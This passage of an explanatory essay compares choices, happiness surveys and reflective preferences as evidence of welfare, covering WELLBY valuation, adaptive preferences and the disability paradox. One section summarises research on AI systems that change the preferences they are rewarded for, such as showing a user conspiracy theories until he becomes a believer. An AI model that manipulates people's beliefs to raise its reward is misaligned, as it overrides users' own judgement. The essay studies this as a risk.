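People can badly misjudge how much they will enjoy two things and still choose the one they will enjoy more. Suppose a woman expects a car to add 8 units of enjoyment to her year and a bicycle to add 4, and the true figures are 4 and 2. If someone offers her either as a present, she will still pick the car, which she will enjoy more. But suppose she has to work overtime to pay for the car, and she knows from experience that the overtime will take away 6. She expects to gain 2 from buying it but loses 2. So her choice between two similar things is better evidence of what she will enjoy than her decision to give up something familiar for something new.

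People can choose badly even between similar things if they get used to one faster than the other. A man might rent a flat with a view over one with a quiet bedroom, then stop noticing the view within a month while the traffic still wakes him every night. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) argue that people underestimate how far they will adapt to new circumstances, and that this distorts their preferences. That would apply most to decisions people make only a few times in their lives, such as where to live.

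Familiarity helps people predict what they will enjoy, but not always. *Back to Bentham?* cites experiments in which people could not predict how their liking for ice cream, low-fat yogurt or a piece of music would change over a week of repeated eating or listening. A diner who has eaten at the same two restaurants for years has a better basis for choosing between them, because she knows how she feels about each after many visits.

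Her choice is weaker evidence when the options differ mainly in length. The man with the phone has had hundreds of evenings to learn how much he enjoys two hours of videos, yet he still expects more from the second hour than he gets. Duration neglect may be part of the reason. If he remembers the funniest video and the last one, two hours will seem about as good as one, so he won't learn from memory to stop earlier.

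## Are happiness surveys a better guide to welfare than choices?

People who misjudge what they will enjoy can still say how their lives are going now. To find out how aircraft noise affects people, a researcher can ask residents under a flight path and similar residents elsewhere how satisfied they are with their lives, and compare the answers. The residents don't have to predict how noise would affect them or say how much they would pay for quiet.

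Happiness surveys measure subjective well-being, meaning people's own reports of how satisfied they are with life or how they feel. Some economists now use these reports instead of choices as evidence of welfare.

### Satisfaction, feeling and purpose

HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) reproduces four questions that Britain's Office for National Statistics asks adults to answer on a scale from 0 to 10. One asks how satisfied they are with their life nowadays. This is a life evaluation, because people have to weigh up their life as a whole. Two ask how happy and how anxious they felt yesterday. These are about feelings, though researchers get closer to momentary feeling by contacting people several times a day. The last asks how far they feel the things they do in life are worthwhile, which measures their sense of purpose.

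A person's answers to different survey questions about well-being can differ a lot. After three hours of sleep, a man with a newborn daughter might give 3 for yesterday's happiness, 8 for life satisfaction and 10 for purpose. Whether he is better off than before she was born depends on which of these matters, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Three views of welfare

On one view, a person's life goes well to the extent that her preferences are satisfied. On another, only the quality of her experience counts. A third view is that some things, such as friendship, health and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

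Suppose a woman is happily married and never learns that her husband stays only for her money. If only experience counts towards welfare, her life goes as well as if he loved her. It goes worse if welfare depends on satisfied preferences, because she wanted to be loved, or if being loved is good for people in itself. Her survey answers and choices would be the same whether or not he loved her, so neither can settle which view is right.

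The man who gives a tenth of his salary to famine relief and Sam, with his spoonful of wasabi, each got what he chose without being better off for it. Such cases are a problem for the preference view. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (2009), the philosopher Dan Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson conclude that welfare is not the satisfaction of preferences. But they think preferences can still be evidence of welfare when people are concerned with their own interests and are good judges of what serves them. A woman buying her usual groceries meets both conditions. The donor doesn't because he is not concerned with his own interests, and Sam doesn't because he misjudged what would serve his.

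The most useful approach seems to be to treat happiness surveys, like choices, as evidence of welfare. A survey might be good evidence of how someone's life is going even if welfare involves more than feeling good.

### Would people choose the happier option?

Suppose you could choose between a job that pays $80,000 and lets you sleep seven and a half hours a night and one that pays $140,000 and lets you sleep six. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) presented this decision and twelve others to 2,699 people: patients in a Denver waiting room, a national telephone sample and students at Cornell University. They asked which option people would choose and which they expected to make them happier or more satisfied with life. Among people who answered both questions, the two answers matched 83% of the time.

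The results behind that average differ greatly between decisions. The table gives some of the results for the students, excluding those who expected to be equally happy either way.

| Decision (A or B) | Expected A to be happier but chose B | Expected B to be happier but chose A |
|---|---|---|
| An apple or an orange | 3% | 2% |
| Going home for Thanksgiving or saving the airfare | 12% | 5% |
| A more sociable college or a more selective one | 22% | 3% |
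| More sleep or more income | 23% | 1% |
| Following a passion or a practical career | 35% | 3% |

The students were most likely to pass up happiness in the kinds of decisions they considered important. In all seven decisions involving money, respondents also favoured it more when choosing than when predicting their well-being.

To find out what else people cared about, the researchers had the students compare the options on eleven other aspects of life. At a given level of expected happiness, students tended to prefer the option that offered more sense of purpose, more control over their lives, more happiness for their family or higher social status. Happiness was still by far the best single predictor, accounting for 38% of the variation in choices on its own. Adding the other eleven aspects raised this only to 41%, but for the choice between a passion and a practical career, it raised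 the figure from 24% to 37%.

When asked about cases in which they had chosen the less happy option, only 7% of students said these choices were mistakes, and 23% expected to regret them. Weak self-control doesn't explain the pattern either, since it was much the same when the researchers asked what people would *want* themselves to choose.

These choices were hypothetical, so the same four economists studied a real one in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (Benjamin, 2014). They surveyed 561 American medical students shortly after the students had submitted their rankings of the hospital programmes where they would like to train. A matching system uses these rankings to assign places. It gives students good reason to rank honestly, and they usually think about their rankings for months. The students rated their top four programmes for the well-being they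 expected there and for features such as prestige and location.

One well-being question asked students to place their life between the worst and the best possible for them, as if on a ladder. When a student's ladder ratings for two programmes differed, the higher-rated programme was also her higher-ranked one in 80% of cases. The figure was 77% for life satisfaction and 71% for happiness on a typical day. These may be overestimates, because students had just reported their rankings and may have adjusted their ratings to match.

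The team then used a version of the logit formula to estimate how much each feature mattered. If two programmes differ only on one feature, and one scores 20 points higher on it out of 100, the estimates imply the following chances that the higher-scoring programme ranks above the other.

| Feature on which it scores higher | In the student's actual ranking | In expected happiness | On the ladder |
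|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige | 62% | 50% | 54% |
| Appeal to the student's partner | 63% | 52% | 55% |
| Career prospects | 65% | 54% | 65% |
| Social life | 58% | 66% | 65% |

To test whether the students were accepting a few hard years to be happier later, the researchers also asked how happy students expected to be in the first ten years of their careers, in the rest of their careers and in retirement. Even the weighted combination of these answers that best fit the rankings gave prestige and the partner's wishes much less weight than the students did.

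The measures can agree on most pairs of programmes despite these differences, because a programme that is better in every respect will rank higher on any measure. They conflict when a student has to give up one good thing for another. Governments face the same kind of trade-off when they weigh quieter nights against cheaper flights.

### How far apart are the answers?

So far, each person's expected well-being has been compared only with her own choices. Comparing the average happiness of two groups is harder. Suppose researchers ask people in two towns to describe themselves as "not too happy", "pretty happy" or "very happy".

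| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average if scored 1, 2, 3 | Average if scored 1, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northtown | 20% | 60% | 20% | 2.00 | 2.80 |
| Southtown | 30% | 35% | 35% | 2.05 | 2.75 |

Southtown is happier if the answers are evenly spaced, but Northtown is happier if the step up from "not too happy" is twice as large as the next one. Both sets of scores keep the answers in the right order, and the survey can't show which is correct. Ordinal utility functions have the same problem, except that here the choice of scores determines which town looks better off.

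If only 15% of Southtown's people were not too happy and 35% were very happy, its average would be higher than Northtown's however one scored the answers. In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argue that even this wouldn't show that Southtown is happier on average, because each answer covers a range of feelings. Southtown's very happy people might be barely happy enough to choose that answer, while Northtown's are ecstatic.

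Researchers often deal with this by assuming that underlying happiness follows a bell curve in each group. Bond and Lang show that, under this assumption, rescaling happiness can always reverse the ranking of the averages unless the two curves have exactly the same spread. Suppose happiness has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 in one group, and a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.5 in the other. Replacing each person's happiness x with exp(x) keeps everyone in the same order but stretches the top of the scale. For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the new average is exp(μ + σ²/2), which is about 4.5 for the first group and 6.9 for the second, so the second group now has the higher average. Bond and Lang reversed standard results in nine well-known areas of happiness research, using transformations they considered plausible.

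Kaiser and Vendrik replied in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (2020) that most reversals require people to use the scale very unevenly, and that the evidence suggests people use it fairly evenly. In German survey data, they found reversals impossible or implausible for almost all the standard variables they examined.

Some of the support for happiness surveys comes from evidence that people's ratings predict what they do. Kaiser and Oswald, in *The Scientific Value of Numerical Measures of Human Feelings* (2022), used surveys that had followed people for years in three countries. The lower people's ratings, the more likely they were to leave a job, a partner or a neighbourhood. The relationship was close to a straight line, as one would expect if the steps on the scale were roughly equal, provided that the chance of leaving also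 rises evenly with unhappiness.

Response times offer another check. Someone just above the line for calling themselves happy should take longer to answer than someone far above it. If 60% of people in each of two towns say they are happy, and those who say so in one town answer much faster, they are probably further above the line. In *Happy Times* (2023), Liu and Netzer report an online experiment confirming that response times carry this kind of information. They used response times to test the usual assumptions about how happiness is distributed, and found that these failed in some cases. On the whole, though, the evidence supported the direction of the conventional results.

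A large difference in reported happiness between similar groups is probably real, but a small difference between groups with very different spreads of answers may depend on how researchers score them.

None of this helps if people use the same number for different feelings. Suppose Ann and Bill both rate their own lives at 7, but after reading the same short description of a neighbour's life, Ann rates it 5 and Bill rates it 8. Ann's 7 then probably stands for a better life than Bill's. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (2023), a working paper by Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, uses calibration questions, which are designed to have the same correct answer for everyone. It found substantial differences in how people use scales, related to age, sex and other characteristics. Correcting for these differences changed some standard results but not others.

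Following the same person over time avoids part of this problem, as long as her use of the scale doesn't change. Someone who recovers from a long illness, for example, may mean something different by a 7 than she did before.

### What is a point of life satisfaction worth?

The British government assigns a monetary value to changes in life satisfaction scores. Its unit, the WELLBY (well-being-adjusted life year), is a change of one point in one person's life satisfaction for one year. HM Treasury recommends valuing it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000.

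The lower figure comes from health policy. The government values a year of life in full health at about £70,000 in 2019 prices. Healthy people rate their lives at about 8 on average, and the Treasury assumes that a life rated 1 is no better than being dead. A healthy year is therefore worth 7 points, which makes each point worth about £10,000.

The upper figure comes from a study estimating that satisfaction rises by 1.96 points for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of income, so an extra pound adds 1.96/M points for someone whose income is M. At average earnings of £30,673, a point is therefore worth £30,673 / 1.96, or about £16,000. The recommended value is the midpoint of the range.

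HM Treasury gives the example of a trial in which a policy raises participants' life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years. Each year of this gain is worth 0.2 × £13,000 = £2,600 per person. Suppose the policy costs £4,500 per person. The table shows the benefit, with the second year discounted at the 1.5% rate in the 2021 guidance.

| Value of a WELLBY | Benefit if the effect lasts two years | Benefit if it lasts one year |
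|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | £3,970 | £2,000 |
| £13,000 | £5,162 | £2,600 |
| £16,000 | £6,353 | £3,200 |

At the central value, the policy is worth £662 more per person than it costs. It isn't worth doing at the lower value, or at any of the values if people get used to the change after a year. An analyst would therefore do well to find out how long the effect lasts before debating how much money a point is worth.

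Analysts update the £13,000 by multiplying it by the rise in prices since 2019 and by the growth in real GDP per head raised to the power of 1.3. If prices had risen by 30% and real GDP per head by 1%, the value would be about £17,100. In June 2026, an MP asked whether the Treasury planned to update the guidance. Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) records that the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, made no commitment but said that the government's new general appraisal guidance reaffirmed the importance of well-being.

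The method is most useful for harms that people have lived through and that have no market price. For example, unemployed people's life satisfaction is about 0.46 points lower even after allowing for their lost income, a difference valued at £5,980 a year. A programme that finds people jobs would look less valuable if evaluators counted only wages.

The government still has to rely on preferences, though. The value of a healthy year comes from surveys of what people would pay to reduce risks to their lives, so the lower figure for a WELLBY is based on stated preferences. The upper figure depends on how much income adds to satisfaction. People give money more weight in their choices than in their predictions of well-being, so Benjamin and colleagues suggest that valuing things by comparing their effect on satisfaction with the effect of income will tend to give higher prices than people would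 actually pay.

A study for the water company Anglian Water fits that pattern. The effect of sewage flooding inside a home on life satisfaction is worth £145,220 per property at the Treasury's values, compared with £101,500 in a stated preference survey. HM Treasury suggests another possible reason for the difference. The first figure reflects floods people had experienced, while the second reflects a hypothetical reduction in risk. If that explains the difference, the higher figure may be the better guide to how bad a flood is.

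### What happiness surveys miss

Some benefits are too small or uncertain to affect anyone's answer. A safer road junction might prevent one death in ten years, and nobody who drives through it will report being more satisfied with life. But people pay for slightly safer cars, so their choices can show how much they value such reductions in risk. HM Treasury advises against using life satisfaction for cases like this, and notes that it is a poor measure of the value people place on things they never use. The woman in Ohio who wants Alaska's coast kept clean may be no less satisfied with her life after an oil spill.

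People also care about things other than their own feelings. Benjamin and colleagues asked some students whether they would rather have been born in 1950 or 1990, and which would make them happier. Most answered 1990 to both questions, but more students chose 1990 while expecting to be happier in 1950 than the reverse. The researchers found a similar result when they asked about living in a world with or without the freedoms women have gained since the 1970s. Someone who gives up some happiness for those freedoms isn't obviously making a mistake, but a government that looked only at happiness would overrule her choice.

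Such choices, like the famine donor's gifts, are better evidence of her values than of her welfare, unless having what she values is part of her welfare. But a student who gives up music for accountancy may be overestimating how much she will enjoy the money. A happiness survey of accountants and musicians ten years into their careers would then help her more than a record of what other students chose.

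## Can preferences formed under deprivation be trusted?

People's choices and reports of happiness depend partly on what they think is possible. A woman who grew up in a village with no school for girls may say she wants no schooling and is satisfied with her life. Someone who relied only on these answers would conclude that the lack of a school does her no harm.

In *Sour grapes*, a chapter from a book first published in 1983, the philosopher Jon Elster (2016) asks why society should aim to satisfy people's wants when those wants may already have shrunk to fit what they can get. He illustrates the problem with the fable of a hungry fox who can't reach some grapes, decides they are sour and stops wanting them. By his own preferences, the fox loses nothing if somebody fences off the vine, but he thinks the grapes are sour only because he can't have them.

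Elster calls a preference adaptive if it forms or changes because an option is out of reach, without the person being aware of it. Other foxes might leave the grapes alone for better reasons. One has tasted them and learned that they are sour. Another still wants them but settles for blackberries. A third knows he will never reach them and deliberately cultivates a taste for blackberries. Elster calls this character planning and doesn't object to it. All four foxes leave the grapes alone, so an observer couldn't tell from that behavior which one has the adaptive preference.

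It is hard to say exactly what makes character planning better. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that an adaptive preference has an explanation that necessarily stays hidden from the person who holds it. The fox could hardly go on thinking the grapes sour if he saw that he thought so only because they were too high. Colburn rejects two other ways to draw the distinction. One is that character planning is conscious, but most preferences form unconsciously, including harmless ones such as wanting to sleep at the end of the day. The other is that in character planning people shape their preferences to fit what they want to want. Against this, Colburn borrows a counterexample from Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman brought up to obey her husband hates washing the dishes but wishes she didn't. If she suppresses her dislike, she hardly seems more in charge of her life.

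### Two people who say they are content

Suppose an interviewer meets the woman who wants no schooling, then a man who lost the use of his legs five years ago and says his life is good.

On Elster's account, whether a preference is adaptive depends only on how the person came to hold it. A woman who lost interest in school when only her brothers could go, and now tells herself that books are dull, has an adaptive preference. A man who knew he would never climb again and took up choral singing instead does not. An interviewer can't easily check these histories, because people can't report a change they didn't notice.

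The account also ignores what the preference is for. Begon points out in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice* that nobody mistrusts a woman's preference not to undergo genital cutting just because she has never thought about her reasons. Another woman may choose the procedure after careful thought, because she needs a husband for financial security. Although her reasoning is sound, her choice is poor evidence of what a just society would offer her.

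Amartya Sen worried less about how preferences form than about using contentment to measure how people are doing. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* quotes his warning that someone hungry, homeless and ill can still score highly on happiness after learning to "take pleasure in small mercies". So the woman and the man may be right about how they feel, but their satisfaction doesn't show that her village needs no school or that his town needs no ramps.

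The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who shares Sen's concern, drew up a list of central capabilities, which are things everyone should be able to do or be. They include getting an adequate education and moving freely from place to place. Someone who can't walk has the capability to move around if they have a wheelchair and the buildings have lifts. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, admits that many women have not wanted some of these capabilities for themselves. In her view, the government should provide a school whether or not a woman says she wants it, but leave her free not to attend.

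Another philosopher, Serene Khader, counts a preference as adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, it formed in conditions that don't favour flourishing, and the person might change it after scrutinising it and experiencing better conditions, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* reports. The woman's preference could meet all three conditions, but the man's doesn't meet the first if he has friends, interests and work he cares about.

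Khader also warns outsiders against three mistakes. They may mistake a choice among bad options for a preference among all options, as when a girl stays at home because the only school is three hours away along a dangerous road. They may overlook a forced trade-off, such as the girl having to choose between school and her parents' support. And they may confuse an unfamiliar way of life with a deprived one, which is the mistake they are most likely to make about the man.

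Khader's account handles these two people best, because an interviewer can use it to tell them apart without knowing the hidden history of their preferences. But the interviewer has to supply a view of what flourishing is, and an interviewer who believes that nobody can flourish without walking will misjudge the man. The reviewer also asks why a reasonable choice made in bad conditions should count as an adaptive preference when only the conditions are at fault.

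An interviewer can learn more by asking people about options they don't have. Begon notes that answers to such questions may be reliable even when people's choices and apparent satisfaction are misleading. A woman who says she wants no schooling may answer differently if asked whether she would attend a free school next door.

### What patients report and what outsiders imagine

People with serious illnesses and disabilities usually rate their lives higher than others expect. In a 1978 study, dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a 0-to-1 scale, while healthy people guessed 0.39. Albrecht and Devlieger named this pattern the disability paradox in 1999. According to *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?*, they interviewed 153 disabled people and found that 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities reported a good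 or excellent quality of life. Doctors tend to share the public's view. In a 2019–20 American survey cited in *Have Almost Fifty Years Of Disability Civil Rights Laws Achieved Equitable Care?*, 82.4% of outpatient physicians said people with significant disabilities have a worse quality of life than others.

Patients might overstate how happy they are, or remember only their better moments. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) tested this with 49 patients who spent about three hours on dialysis three times a week, and 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped about every 90 minutes, and they rated how they felt from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). The patients averaged 0.70 and the healthy group 0.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance.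 A study of this size would probably have detected a gap of 0.23, so any real difference was probably small.

The patients also estimated their own moods quite accurately, which is evidence against their having exaggerated. The healthy group underestimated both their own moods and how they would feel on dialysis. Yet according to the British Psychological Society's summary, the patients thought they would have been much happier if they had never fallen ill. So people may not realise how much they have adapted.

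Adaptation isn't always this complete. *Using Ecological Momentary Assessment to Redefine Postdialysis Fatigue*, a later study of 156 patients, found that many felt more tired and in a worse mood after a dialysis session. In *Flourishing and its influencing factors among maintenance hemodialysis patients in Shanghai, China*, patients averaged 6.28 out of 10 on a measure of flourishing, while the general population typically scores above 7.

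### Why the ratings differ

Part of the explanation is that patients' lives really improve as they learn to use a wheelchair, find new hobbies and come to care about different things. Outsiders who imagine the illness tend to overlook these improvements, as well as the many parts of life the illness would leave unchanged.

General cheerfulness doesn't seem to fully explain why people with a chronic illness say they are happy with their lives. In *Beyond Disease*, people with multiple sclerosis were about as happy with life in general as a comparison group (5.03 against 5.08), but much less happy with their health (4.37 against 5.45). If they had simply learned to give high ratings, they would presumably have rated their health highly too.

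Patients may also use the rating scale differently. Edelaar-Peeters and Stiggelbout (2013), in *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?*, followed 44 people with recent spinal cord injuries, who marked their health on a line from death (0) to perfect health (1). They also answered a time trade-off, which gives a score of 0.5 to someone who would accept 10 years in perfect health instead of 20 years in their current health.

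| | Early in rehabilitation | Before going home | At home | Early prediction for life at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark on the line | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Time trade-off | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.61 |

When the patients marked their health on the line, they seemed to have improved very little, and their predictions seemed too optimistic. Measured by time trade-off, they improved a lot, and their average prediction was about right. Once home, they marked their health before discharge at 0.59, though they had marked it at 0.67 at the time. Their standards had probably risen, so their marks on the line understated the improvement. This is the opposite of what we would expect if contented patients had merely lowered their standards.

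A score of 0.69 also means that the average patient would give up nearly a third of their remaining life for perfect health. People can be content with life after an injury and still badly want a cure, and a satisfaction rating doesn't measure how much they want one.

Outsiders' ratings are no more stable. In *It must be awful for them*, Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2006) asked 159 lung patients and 196 healthy people to rate life with mild or severe lung disease out of 100. Healthy people rated the mild disease 16 points above the severe one when each person saw only one description, and 45 points above it when they saw five together. Among patients, the gap grew from 29 to 67 points. Still, *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* concludes from earlier research that how people use the scale can't be the main reason patients and outsiders disagree.

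The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects to dismissing disabled people's reports as adaptive. Begon quotes her warning that the idea of adaptive preferences, misapplied, can "simply entrench pre-existing biases". An outsider who is sure that disability is a tragedy can treat every contented disabled person as a victim of adaptation, and then nothing disabled people say could change his mind. Barnes (2016) adds that judging what a marginalised group says about itself raises further problems, because outsiders already tend to discount it.

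Her objection is persuasive in the man's case. He has lived both with and without the use of his legs, and the dialysis study suggests that such reports can match how people feel from hour to hour. The woman has never been to school, so her satisfaction is weak evidence of how she would find it. Neither someone disabled from birth nor the people who pity them can compare the two lives from experience.

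### When the options change

If the woman lost interest in school because it was out of reach, bringing it within reach might revive her interest. A government that can open only a few schools at a time could test this by choosing the first villages at random and later asking girls there and in the other villages whether they want to go to school. If many more girls said yes in the villages with new schools, their earlier lack of interest would have been weak evidence of what they would want with a real choice. This result wouldn't prove that anyone had fooled herself as the fox did, because some girls might have become interested by learning what school was like.

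Patients who regain an option sometimes change their view of life without it. Some people treated for bowel cancer live with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body, until surgeons reverse it. According to *Systematic review of health state utility values*, former patients valued life with a colostomy 0.20 lower than current patients did. Both groups had experienced it, so lack of experience can't explain the difference. The current patients may have adapted, or the former ones may remember the worst parts. The comparison doesn't show whose judgement is better.

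### Overruling people for their own good

Anyone who sets aside what a person says she wants risks paternalism. Nussbaum replies that her list of capabilities only adds options, which people can refuse. But she concedes that her idea of choice, with its stress on critical reasoning, doesn't match the way many people make decisions. Khader proposes that outsiders and the people concerned work out together what a better life would be and how to reach it. She admits that a person who really doesn't want to flourish remains a hard case for this approach.

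In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, Bruckner (2011) replies that Colburn has not shown anything to be wrong with preferences that form covertly. Bruckner has also defended many adaptive preferences as rational, provided that the person would endorse them on reflection. Suppose a girl whose family couldn't afford a piano loses interest in music and becomes a nurse. She may never realise why she lost interest, but if she would stand by her career after thinking it over, how she came to it is no reason to doubt that nursing suits her.

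This is a good defence of the nurse, but it is weaker if deprivation has also limited what a person can imagine when she reflects. Begon's distinction helps here, because someone can be a reliable guide to her own well-being without being a reliable guide to what society owes her. So a charity could help the woman with the farm she says she cares about, and the government could still build the school.

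### A learner that changes what it measures

A government that keeps girls out of school and then asks them whether they want to go has helped shape their answers. An AI system that learns people's preferences while influencing them has the same problem. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, note that training methods usually assume a single, fixed reward function, the rule that scores what the system does. In their model, the score also depends on the person's state of mind, which the system can change.

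In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would now score each one at −100, but after seeing the first, he becomes a believer and would score each one at +100. Showing him nothing scores zero, and the system has three chances to show him a theory.

| Whose judgement counts | First | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | −100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
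| Bob's at the start | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| Bob's at the end | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |

A system that maximises the first or last total will change the fox's preference. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time are closest to the first row. The easiest way for such a system to satisfy the fox would be to convince him that the grapes were sour.

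Relying on Bob's initial judgement protects him here, but if he had begun as a believer, the system would work to keep him one. Relying on initial judgements can also make people miserable. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it, and an assistant that followed his original ambition would push him into it anyway. Planning only one step ahead doesn't remove the problem either, because clickbait is rewarding at first and does its damage later.

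Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either risks undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful. One objective they propose lets the system influence a person only if every version of the person it could bring about would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. For Bob, that rules out everything except inaction. A system advising the woman could perhaps tell her that a school had opened, if no version of her would mind knowing, but it couldn't press her to enrol.

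They define influence as a departure from how a person's preferences would have developed without the system. A company could estimate this by withholding its recommendations from a random group of users and comparing their preferences with everyone else's a year later. The comparison would show how far the system had changed what people wanted, but the company would need other evidence to tell whether they were better off.

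## Do preferences held after reflection deserve more weight?

People change their minds for good reasons as well as bad ones. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but doesn't know they are incompatible. If a friend told her what the marriage would be like and she lost interest, few people would call that manipulation. Her new preference seems a better guide to her welfare than the old one because it is better informed.

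Reflection doesn't always improve a preference. The friend might be wrong, very persuasive, or biased because she wants to marry the sweetheart herself. So before giving extra weight to what people want after reflection, a learner needs to know what kind of reflection improves a preference and whether people actually reflect that way.

### The informed self

Some philosophers define what is good for a person as what she would want if she knew enough. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", which means bringing the relevant facts to mind repeatedly and vividly when they matter. A smoker might picture a cancer ward every time he reached for a cigarette. If he still wanted to smoke after months of this, his desire would be rational in Brandt's sense. Brandt allowed only facts and logic in the therapy,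 which ruled out the use of praise, threats or a doctor's prestige.

Thinking about facts can also change a desire in ways that have little to do with how good the desired thing is. A man who vividly pictured his own digestion at every meal might lose his appetite, but that wouldn't show that eating was bad for him.

Peter Railton's 1986 version relies on an ideal adviser. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) quotes Railton's formula that a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. An informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

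When a person's fully informed self acts as their adviser, it has to say what it wants for the actual person, because what it wants for itself may not help them. For example, a lost walker needs a map. If he knew everything, he wouldn't want a map for himself, but he would still want his lost self to have one.

### Can one adviser compare every life?

Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that no adviser could be informed enough to compare the lives a person might lead, because she would have to know what each is like from the inside. One example is an Amish woman who knows nothing of the alternatives to her way of life. An adviser who has already lived as a banker can't experience that life as the woman does, because not knowing about bankers is part of it. If the adviser lives the Amish life first, it will colour her experience of banking. She could lose her memory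 between lives and get all the memories back at the end, but nobody knows whether a person in that condition could judge sensibly.

Two lives can be hard to compare if each changes the standards a person uses to judge it. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* gives the example of someone who, if she marries, will come to expect perfection and wish she had stayed single. If she stays single, she will expect less and wish she had married. She will prefer the life she didn't choose, so asking her afterwards doesn't settle which is better.

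Connie Rosati questions the authority of a fully informed adviser. According to Norlin's (1995) review of Rosati's paper from that year, she argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. An adviser who had learned what every possible life is like might care about very different things. Suppose a cellist's fully informed self finds music trivial and recommends a career in shipping. The cellist could reasonably reply that this adviser's concerns are too different from her own to settle what is good for her.

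In a thesis on the full-information account, Beaulieu (1997) answers part of Rosati's case. Rosati says that the account ties a person to her current motivations and so can't help her decide what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are among those motivations. If the cellist's ideal is a life devoted to music, an adviser who discards it is no longer advising *her*. This reply helps with the cellist's case but not with the Amish woman's.

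Another reply is to accept that neither of two lives is better for a person if some well-informed versions of her would recommend one and some the other. Bernheim and Rangel's rule similarly leaves two options unranked when a person's choice between them depends on how they are framed. This seems a minor drawback for a theory of welfare, but it means the theory can't guide her in the decisions she is most likely to agonise over.

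These objections are strongest against the claim that the adviser's reaction is what *makes* something good for a person. According to a passage quoted in *Against Utilitarianism*, a forum post about Sobel's 1994 paper, philosophers who appeal to idealised reactions typically believe this claim. A learner looking for evidence needs only the weaker claim that people usually judge options better when they know more about them. A man who has never tasted pineapple can find out whether he prefers it to mango by eating a slice of each, without first living every possible life. The objections still matter for decisions such as whether to marry or join a religious order, because no amount of available information lets a person compare those options.

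### Breaking one's own rules

Reflection can also show people that their choices conflict with a principle they accept. At a conference in Paris in 1952, the economist Maurice Allais asked the statistician Leonard Savage to choose between lotteries, and Savage's answers violated an axiom of his own theory of rational choice. Savage thought it over, changed an answer and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought the original answers were reasonable.

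Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, presented six axioms to 110 people, mostly students, as simple rules about coloured circles that stood for lotteries. For each rule, people decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves, with real money at stake. They did the same for six deliberately silly opposites, such as a rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should pick C over A. People accepted the real rules about 85% of the time and the silly ones about 11% of the time.

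The participants then made 33 choices between lotteries. Accepting a rule evidently did not help them follow it. Those who had accepted a rule violated it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had rejected it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants each of their violations next to the rule they had accepted. Participants could change their lottery choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither.

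| Rule violated | Number of violations | Changed lottery choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who picks A from A, B and C also picks A from A and B | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six real rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All six silly rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

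Independence means that a preference between two lotteries shouldn't change when each is mixed with the same third lottery. The woman who was drawn to a guaranteed prize but switched when every chance was divided by four would violate it. Dominance means choosing the lottery that gives at least as good a chance as the other of beating any sum.

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations are often mistakes by people's own standards. The silly rules are a useful check on this conclusion, because some people will change their answers to fit any rule they have accepted. In a follow-up with 500 people online, participants changed their lottery choices to fit independence in 31% of violations, and they changed them to fit its silly opposite at the same rate. That tendency could therefore account for all of the changes made to fit independence in the follow-up.

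Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data and ran a replication with 451 people focused on the first rule in the table. They confirmed that people want to follow the axioms, but found that people see violations as mistakes only for that rule and transitivity. They suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of the more complex axioms even when someone points them out.

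People may also have reasons for breaking a rule. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) included a choice between these two lotteries, with one random draw deciding both payouts.

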